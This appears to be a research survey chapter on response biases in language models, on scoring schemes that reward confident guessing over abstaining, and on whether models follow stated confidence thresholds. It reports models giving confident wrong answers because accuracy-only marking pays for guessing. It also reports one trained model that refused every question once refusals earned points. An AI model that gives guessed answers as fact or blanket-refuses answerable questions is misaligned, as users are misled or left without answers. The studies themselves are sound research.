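Huang's follow-up gives another reason for caution, because the results depend on the questions as well as the model. Besides swapping "approve" and "oppose", a tester can reverse a question by rewriting it so that "yes" means the other course, as in "Would you turn the ship back?" and "Would you sail on?" With questions rewritten this way, Luna's pull toward affirming shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, with no value distinguishable from zero, and a word effect of −0.29 appeared. Huang therefore limits the +0.42 to the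 approve/oppose design. The Claude models became more extreme with the rewritten questions, and Haiku's contrast went from −0.74 to −0.94.

All 23 configurations had at least one effect distinguishable from zero, and 20 still did after correction for multiple comparisons. Newer models were not reliably better. In the yes/no questions, both Gemini models leaned toward the first option, while every sizeable position effect in a Claude model was toward the last. Because the direction varies between models, a tester can't correct for yes/no bias by subtracting a standard amount.

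Reasoning before answering reduced the biggest biases. Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. Luna's contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, but its pull toward affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as the reasoning setting went up. The setting doesn't guarantee that a model will reason, since Claude Sonnet 5 on "low" used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of its answers.

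Biases can also change without an announced update. Huang compared answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in June and August 2026 under the same model name. A measure of its order effect roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while its yes/no contrast was −0.273 both times. The comparison was small, but it suggests that researchers testing for response bias should record the date as well as the model name.

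### Why close questions show the most bias

A pull toward "no" has little effect on a model with a strong opinion and a lot on one that is torn. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The model's stance, θ, runs from −1 to 1 and comes from ratings instead of yes/no answers. The offset m is how far the format shifts the model's answers, in the same units as θ. The width s determines how abruptly the answers change as the stance crosses zero. When s is small, the model almost always strongly favors one answer, and as s grows, its answers are mixed over a wider range of stances.

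For Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the fitted values for the answer word are m = −0.416 and s = 0.375. On a dilemma where the model is exactly torn, θ = 0 and

p₊ = σ(−0.416 / 0.375) = σ(−1.11) = 0.25

p₋ = σ(0.416 / 0.375) = σ(1.11) = 0.75

So the model approves of the course only 25% of the time, and declines to oppose it 75% of the time. In other words, it answers "no" to both questions three times out of four. The highest stance it had on any of the 18 dilemmas was 0.72, and the comparison looks like this:

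| Stance from ratings (θ) | "Yes" to "approve?" (p₊) | "No" to "oppose?" (p₋) | Bias (b) | Stance from yes/no answers (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.95 | −0.26 | 0.65 |

The offset is the same in both rows, but the visible bias is about half as large in the second. Counterbalancing recovers the correct answer for the torn model, since 0.25 and 0.75 average to 0.50. In the second row it gives 0.82 instead of the 0.87 that the curve would give without the offset, so averaging removes most of the bias but makes the stance look slightly weaker than it is.

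A test made up of easy questions can therefore make a biased model look unbiased. Gemini 3 Flash had a yes/no contrast of only −0.03, but it was close to torn on just three of the 18 dilemmas, so a bias had little chance to show. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a contrast of +0.01 and was close to torn on 17, which is much better evidence that its bias is small. Lee and colleagues' results fit this account. They selected their 218 scenarios because a model gave conflicting answers to them when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The rate of double "no" was 30% in those scenarios, but only about 12% in the ones they left out, where the model's answers did not conflict.

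Huang tested the curve by using Haiku's fitted values to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas before looking at the answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the actual one was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the actual one was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, however, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For the position effect, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The curve explains well why bias depends on the choice of questions, but it isn't much use for correcting a single answer.

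### Whether ratings are a better reference

The argument so far uses ratings to measure what a model thinks, but a rating scale is also a format. Huang took 24 different ratings of each dilemma. The questions varied in scale (0–10 or 0–100), in wording (whether a course of action was acceptable, was right or should happen), and in whether a high number meant approval or disapproval. Half the questions were about the greater-good course and half were about the alternative. The stance θ is the average acceptability of the greater-good course minus that of the alternative.

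Ratings varied less across these 24 versions than they would if they were as fragile as yes/no answers. Their spread, which Huang calls incoherence, was between 0.10 and 0.21 depending on the configuration, on a scale from −1 to 1, while yes/no effects were as large as 0.9. Huang argues that when the two formats disagree, the error is usually in the yes/no answers.

This is convincing for Sonnet 4.5, whose incoherence was 0.14 and whose yes/no contrast was −0.91, but less so for the other models. The yes/no contrast is larger in size than the incoherence of the ratings in only nine of the 23 configurations, all of them Claude models. For GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, the contrast is 0.04 in size and the incoherence is 0.10. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because the incoherence counts every kind of disagreement among the ratings, while the contrast is an average over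 dilemmas, so opposite errors can cancel out. Still, these figures don't show that ratings are generally steadier than yes/no answers.

Agreement among the 24 versions is evidence of what survey researchers call reliability, but the answers could still be inaccurate because all 24 versions could share an error. Huang says that graded questions can carry their own biases, and measured some of them. About 45% of the variation between versions came from the choice among "acceptable", "right" and "should", and about 20% from whether high numbers meant approval or disapproval. Whether the scale ended at 10 or 100 hardly mattered. This breakdown covers only differences between versions, so it would not reveal an error common to all of them.

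In their second task, Lu and colleagues compared the models' answers with headline ratings from eight people. Against those ratings, the models' answers on the scale showed no significant overall bias, while their binary answers leaned negative. This favours the scale only weakly, because the estimated bias of the binary answers was barely distinguishable from zero, and the people had also used a scale, so their ratings were already closer in form to one of the two formats.

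### Answers in free text

A better check is a format with neither numbers nor a fixed set of answers. Huang gave the models each dilemma with the two courses of action and asked them, in twelve versions of the request, to say in their own words what they would do. A second model read each reply and recorded the chosen course, or the lack of a clear commitment, without giving its own moral opinion.

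The models rarely hedged and the transcription introduced little new bias, either of which could have made the method fail. Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 of the configurations and had two models from different companies transcribe them. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of cases. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to a decision, never about which decision it made. Reversing the order of the options for the transcribing model, or giving them neutral labels, did not turn any decision into its opposite.

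Huang then compared the free-text decisions with the other two measures, dilemma by dilemma. Across configurations, the median correlation with the free-text decisions was 0.87 for both the ratings and the counterbalanced yes/no answers. The ratings were closer to the free text in ten configurations, the yes/no answers were closer in another ten, and the two tied in one. If free text is a fair standard, ratings have no general advantage over yes/no questions asked both ways round, and the problem with yes/no questions comes mainly from asking them only one way.

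Sonnet 4.5 is an exception. Without reasoning, its counterbalanced yes/no answers correlated at only 0.70 with its free-text decisions, compared with 0.84 for its ratings. Counterbalancing can correct a bias that only shifts the answers, but a model that answers "no" to nearly everything gets a stance near zero on every dilemma, and averaging can't recover the differences between dilemmas.

Free text also has limits. Huang's prompt asked for a single course of action, so the models still had to choose. Each transcribed reply records a side but not a degree of confidence, which comes only from combining the replies to the twelve versions. Correlations reflect how a model orders the dilemmas, so they could miss a bias that shifted every answer equally. Huang also marked 120 difficult replies without seeing the two models' verdicts on them, and agreed with one model on 88% and the other on 78%.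 Nearly all the disagreements were over the hardest part of the transcription, telling a weak commitment from none.

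## How scoring treats right, wrong and unsure answers

A reply that commits to no answer still needs a mark. Most tests of knowledge give it zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average scores are:

answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining = 0

If a right answer earns one point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A guess of September 10 has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses gets about ten points and gives about 3,640 wrong answers, while a model that always says "I don't know" gets zero points.

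In AI research, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. In the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that tests encourage hallucination when they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. They give a proof, which they call trivial, that guessing is the best policy under this scoring whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, as long as some answer would earn the point.

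Right-or-nothing marking is useful when every model guesses if unsure, because differences in accuracy then reflect how much the models know, not how cautious they are. The comparison is misleading when some models guess and others decline.

### Penalizing wrong answers

To put the confidence threshold at a chosen value t, a tester can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then:

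p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it.

| Threshold (t) | Wrong answer | Average score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | −3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −1 |

The preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

Another way to discourage guessing is to give 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p points on average, so answering again gives the higher average score only when p is above t. This is the same rule on a different scale. Subtracting t from every mark and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). Because every mark is converted the same way, the two versions rank models in the same order.

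The fewer options a question has, the larger the penalty for a wrong answer must be to give a model a reason to say "unsure". On a yes/no question, a model that picks the likelier answer is always at least 50% confident in it. A confidence threshold of 0.5 or lower therefore gives the model no reason to say "unsure", even if a wrong answer loses a full point. With four options, the same is true of thresholds up to 0.25.

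Models A and B from the earlier example both get 79 of 100 statements right when they have to answer, but model A gives low confidence figures for 40 of its answers. If it declines to judge those statements, it has 57 right answers and three wrong ones.

| Threshold (t) | Model A, declining 40 | Model A, forced to answer | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 79 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 58 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16 | 16 |
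| 0.9 | 30 | −110 | −110 |

At t = 0.75, model A gets 57 − (3 × 3) = 48 points if it may abstain. Model B gets 79 − (21 × 3) = 16, and so does model A if it has to answer everything. Model A's doubtful answers are 55% likely to be right, so declining them lowers its score when t is below 0.55 and raises it when t is above 0.55. Without an "unsure" option, a penalty would lower both models' scores equally and provide no new information about them.

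### What popular benchmarks reward

*Nature* published a revised version of the preprint in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine of the benchmarks gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patch works, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

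In WildBench, language models grade replies to requests from real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer that is partly false.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues mention exceptions. HELM, a large collection of AI tests, includes questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer, though the leaderboard they examined doesn't include those questions. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

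To show how scoring by accuracy can favour guessing, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question with no added instruction, then repeated the test with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
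| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5 mini's, but it gives 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions. A penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer would put GPT-5 mini ahead. OpenAI had earlier published somewhat different figures for the same comparison, with the same pattern. In those figures, GPT-5 mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

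When both models guess, GPT-5 mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from declining to answer, not from knowing less. Telling GPT-5 mini to guess produced about 62 more answers per hundred questions but only about six more right ones, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. It still declined too few questions for a threshold of 0.5, where it would score −4.8 points per hundred questions, compared with zero for a model that never answered.

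### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the marking scheme in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and listing the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Similarly, India's JEE exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers and stated the rule in the instructions.

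Kalai and colleagues argue that tests should state the penalty for a wrong answer because the right penalty depends on the situation. In one of their examples, inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that often abstains will do well under harsh marking, and one that usually guesses will do well under lenient marking. A model that is told the penalty could do well under both. They want to add these instructions to the popular benchmarks because they think a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

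They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models and a simple check meant to reduce hallucination. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The first answer stood if they did, and otherwise the reply became "I don't know". Each cell below gives the average score without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, stated |
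|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The gap between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. On plain questions, the check reduced this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. But the check also lowered every model's accuracy, by between 3 and 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to reject it.

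Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics favour the check at every penalty, including zero. At zero, abstaining was pointless, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining. The gain of one or two points in the third column therefore comes from having two attempts, which makes the result at zero weaker support for their conclusion.

The second column shows that the check also improves scores when the question doesn't mention the penalty, so the penalty itself makes the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty mainly helped the models without the check. Grok 4, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But without the check, all four models still scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, which shows that they answered too often. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so plain questions are closer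 to ordinary use.

### How penalties rearrange a ranking

Giving a model documents to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the search may not find an answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. Each product answered 1,000 factual questions three times, using the same 1,000 documents. The scoring deducted four points for a wrong answer, which set the threshold at 4/5 = 0.8, but the products received no information about the penalty.

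The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions. The study counted any answer to these as wrong, even if it was true, because a product of this kind is supposed to rely on its documents. The numbers in parentheses below are recalculated without this rule.

| Cost of a wrong answer | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 0.925 (0.929) | 0.916 (0.938) | 0.840 (0.844) |
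| 4 | 0.862 (0.872) | 0.793 (0.848) | 0.767 (0.777) |
| 9 | 0.757 (0.777) | 0.588 (0.698) | 0.645 (0.665) |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's product ranks first at a penalty of four, with or without the special rule. The evidence for this reversal is not strong, since OpenAI's lead of 0.069 narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons and shrinks to 0.024 without the rule. OpenAI's lead at a penalty of one and CustomGPT.ai's move past Gemini at a penalty of nine occur only with the rule.

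CustomGPT.ai's product declined 11.1% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for OpenAI's and 0.2% for Gemini, although only the other two had explicit instructions to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer. It still came last with a penalty of four for wrong answers, because it usually declined questions that the documents could answer. A penalty makes declining worthwhile only when the answer would probably have been wrong.

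### Threshold rules and the Brier score

Under a threshold rule, all that matters is whether the model's confidence is above or below t. If the model states its confidence as a number, the tester can use the Brier score instead. Suppose the model's real chance of being right is p and it states c. Its average squared error is:

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p, so the best policy is to state the true probability.

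The Brier score penalizes any miscalibration, while threshold rules penalize it only when it changes whether the model answers. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of being right but claims 90%, the exaggeration adds 0.3² = 0.09 to its average Brier score. Under a threshold of 0.5, the exaggeration doesn't affect its score, because the model should answer at either confidence level. Under a threshold of 0.75, the model answers when it should decline, which lowers its average score by 0.6 points.

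There is also an exact connection between them. Take the version of the threshold rule that gives t points for abstaining, and assume that the model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, an answer earns:

- c + (1 − c²)/2 if it is right
- (1 − c²)/2 if it is wrong

Averaging these over all the questions gives:

average mark = ½ × (1 + accuracy − Brier score)

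For models A and B this comes to 0.831 and 0.799. The Brier score, combined with accuracy, therefore summarizes how a model would do if every threshold were equally likely. It is useful when the tester doesn't know how much harm mistakes will do. If the tester does know, a threshold rule fits better. A single answer can add at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, whereas under a threshold rule with t = 0.9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones.

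The Brier score is misleading when reported without accuracy. A model that answers every open question wrongly, and states 0% confidence each time, gets a perfect Brier score of zero. Kalai and colleagues raise the same problem with calibration error. A wrong answer marked "0%" is also worse than no answer for users who ignore low-confidence warnings, as Kalai and colleagues point out some do.

### Whether marking causes hallucination

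Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin while a model is learning to predict text, before anyone scores its answers. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, may appear in that text only once, and no pattern would let the model work out a birthday it hasn't learned. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model whose probabilities match that text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

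Developers use scores later, when they refine the model and choose between versions of it. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but says they encourage guessing, so its claim is about why hallucinations persist.

Even this narrower claim goes beyond the proof, which shows that guessing gets the best score but not that developers train models to guess or select models that do. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google publish results on these benchmarks. Their experiment shows that judging the consistency check by accuracy would count against it, but they don't give an example of a developer rejecting such a method for that reason.

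Some of their own results suggest that the pressure is limited. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. The scores on plain questions also imply that Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of them and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. Anthropic and Google face the same leaderboards, so something else must explain much of the difference. The models declined too rarely under stated penalties, perhaps out of habit from earlier training that gave credit only for right answers, or perhaps because they are bad at judging what they know. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

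Training experiments are a more direct test, because researchers can change the marks while keeping the model and the questions the same. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and the mark for abstaining, r, varied. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's chance of being right, p, is above (1 + r)/2.

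| Mark for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

When abstaining scored −0.5, the same as the expected score for a random guess among four options, neither model declined any questions. Both declined more as the score for abstaining rose. Before training, when Qwen could decline, it answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. After training with an abstention score of 0.3, both figures fell by about 17 percentage points, so the answers it gave up were right only about half the time. Declining those questions makes sense because a score of 0.3 favors answering only when the chance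 of being right is above 65%, though a user who can tolerate more mistakes might prefer the original model.

Granite refused every question when a refusal earned 0.3 points, which shows how easily this training can go too far. Refusing everything earns 30 points per hundred questions. The behaviour Granite learned when refusals earned 0 would have earned about 32 under the same scoring, so keeping its few good answers would have added little reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, which makes small differences unreliable, but a rise in refusals from 0% to 100% is far too large to be chance.

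Rewarding abstention works only if the model sometimes abstains during training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know", so there was almost nothing to reward, and it still never abstained after training with a mark of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues then added an earlier stage of training on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. With this stage and a mark of −0.5 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 39% of the problems. Compared with the untrained model, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and right answers from 46% to 35%.

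A binary reward can also encourage abstention. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response 1 if nothing in it contradicted documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. In short-answer tests that allowed Qwen3-8B to decline, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, according to the paper's introduction. The abstract gives smaller relative reductions, 44.4% on one test and 21.7% on another, so the size of the effect is unclear. When the model had to make its best guess, its accuracy was largely unchanged.

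With this binary reward alone, a model could get a perfect score by always abstaining. To counter this, Chen and colleagues penalized the model for drifting too far from its original version, and stopped training if performance on any general test dropped by more than 10%. They also tried a graded reward based on the share of correct claims in a response. In long-form answers, it reduced hallucination less than the binary reward did, and it lowered the model's score on a test of general instructions by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the binary reward. They attribute the difference partly to models gaining partial credit by changing their style. They also found that mistakes in retrieving documents and checking claims distorted the graded reward more.

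Both studies show that the scoring used in training can cause or prevent guessing. They rewarded abstention and factual accuracy rather than accurate confidence estimates, so they don't show whether training on the Brier score would work as well. The evidence that public leaderboards affect how developers score answers in training is still indirect, because neither study changed a leaderboard and observed how developers responded.

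## What happens when an "unsure" option is added

Even when a marking scheme makes "unsure" the best answer to some questions, the model still has to recognize which ones, and a high rate of "unsure" answers doesn't show that it has. The model might choose "unsure" because it doubts its answer, or because the prompt offers the option.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) identifies three requirements for a model to follow a rule such as "answer only if you are more than 75% sure". The model must be allowed to abstain, it must apply the threshold to its chance of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that chance.

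Suppose two models are both 60% confident in their answers to a question about Lake Baikal, and both reply "unsure" when the prompt sets the threshold for answering at 75% confidence. The first compares its confidence with the threshold, while the second picks "unsure" whenever a prompt mentions it. The tester can tell them apart by lowering the threshold to 50%, because the first model will then answer and the second will still reply "unsure".

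### The option and the threshold

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at successive stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The main comparison used 500 questions, half from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. After each question, the prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording to tell the model to abstain if the probability of being correct was below *t*, and that abstaining would earn *t* points. A second version of the prompt added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

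| Average abstention rate | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line raised abstention by 71 percentage points at t = 0.75, and by 50 points when the prompt stated no rule. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have increased abstention.

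At 93%, abstention had little room to rise, so the flat second row isn't conclusive by itself. But abstention also didn't rise without the line, where it had plenty of room. Moon also tried eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, some of which abstained on only 40% to 65% of the questions when the prompt included the line. Raising the threshold changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points across the eight models. Moon did not test any frontier models.

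Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, abstention was 24% when the prompt described the rule as points lost for mistakes, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. When the prompt gave no threshold and told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, abstention was 55%. The "I abstain" line both names a way to abstain and demands a short reply. The increase more likely came from naming a way to abstain, because asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%.

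### Decisions that no fixed belief can explain

Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.99. A model that is 80% confident should answer at 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9 and above. Whatever its confidence, a model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at every higher one, so this monotonicity check doesn't require knowing how confident the model is.

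In the prompts without the "I abstain" line, an average of 13.5% of questions failed the check, with individual checkpoints ranging from 1.4% to 40.1%. The stated threshold might have changed how confident the models were, which would make some of these reversals legitimate.

The result also depends on what counts as abstaining. Moon's main method used a language model to judge whether each reply gave an answer. A stricter method counted only replies that declared an abstention in their first sentence. Under that method, 32% to 54% of questions still failed for the OLMo 3 checkpoints, but at most 2.3% did for the others, which rarely declared their abstentions so plainly.

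A model can pass the check without following the rule, for example by abstaining every time. With the "I abstain" line, no checkpoint failed on more than 7.6% of questions, mainly because the models abstained on nearly all of them. Abstaining that often would be reasonable if their confidence in almost every answer was below 50%. When Moon forced them to answer, they got only 35% to 61% of the full set of 1,000 questions right, so low confidence on many questions was not unreasonable.

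But the models' own token probabilities supported answering much more often. Moon took each model's P(True) for its forced answer and adjusted it to match how often such answers were right. Following this adjusted figure at t = 0.5 would have meant answering 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7%.

### Supplying the probability

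A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed a model its own answer to a question, told it the probability that the answer was correct, gave it the threshold rule, and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9, while at 95% it should answer in both cases.

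Write D(c) for how much less likely the model is to answer at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5, when the stated probability is c%. Moon's measure of responsiveness is:

average of D(60), D(70), D(80) and D(85) − average of D(20), D(40) and D(95)

The rule requires different decisions at the two thresholds only for the values in the first average. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. A model with its thresholds in the right places could score as low as 0.22 if it responded gradually instead of switching abruptly, but the 12 checkpoints averaged only 0.037.

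Some models may not have taken the stated probability as given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability, so their results don't isolate the use of the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability and still barely responded to the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer, leaving only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached between 0.30 and 0.51. They could partly apply the rule to numbers alone, but hardly did so when the prompt included a question and answer.

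Two larger models show a similar gap. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test with supplied probabilities, and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they had to decide for themselves whether to answer questions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A tester can have the model answer every question and then filter the answers with a separate program. In Moon's version, the program releases an answer only if its adjusted P(True) is above *t*, so raising *t* can never increase the number of answers released.

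| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered / accuracy | Outside threshold: answered / accuracy | Score advantage of outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 82% | 46% / 71% | +0.067 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 84% | 17% / 82% | +0.004 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 81% | 4% / 89% | +0.006 |

The scores follow the rule stated in the prompt. The outside threshold is clearly better at 0.5, mostly because it leads to more questions being answered. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 both methods score within 0.01 of a model that never answers.

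These results also make the outside threshold look better than it is, because Moon adjusted P(True) using right and wrong answers from the same set of questions. When the adjustment came from TriviaQA and the test from PopQA, the program released 29% of the answers at t = 0.75 and scored 0.071 below the "I abstain" line, so releasing nothing would have scored higher. When the adjustment came from PopQA and the test from TriviaQA, the program was cautious and scored 0.104 above the line at t = 0.5. Using the unadjusted P(True) also scored worse than never answering at t = 0.75. An outside threshold therefore makes the decisions consistent, but their quality still depends on the quality of the confidence figures.

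Training the model to decide when to answer had its own problems. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. A lower threshold should produce more answers, but the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and only 17% at 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds got the order right, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But the behavior of both versions depended on the exact form of the prompt. Asking for a reply of only a few words made them answer at least 93% of the questions at 0.75.

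### Whether higher stakes lead to more abstention

Moon's results might apply only to small models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, using a method called RiskEval. Each prompt offered one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a stated penalty for a wrong answer, which varied from 0.1 to 100 points. As the penalty increases over that range, the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile rises from 9% to 99%, but the models' abstention rates hardly changed. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

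On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%. At a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least 91%. The model's decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. When Wang and colleagues made those decisions for it by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence, its score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty.

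Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate when they may be wrong but don't use that estimate to decide whether to answer. Every model scored better with the outside threshold, which supports this conclusion. But all ten still scored worse on this test than a model that never answers. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of at least 47 percentage points, so on these very hard questions they lacked both a reliable confidence estimate and a good rule for when to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that frontier models are "effectively penalty-blind" even when the prompt states the penalty.

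Other experiments found that stakes do have an effect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four options and told them to abstain if their confidence was below a stated percentage. Models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they did not follow the instruction exactly. According to Moon's summary of the results, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although it had no reason to abstain on any of them, since a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

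The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to the instruction, but not that it usually would.

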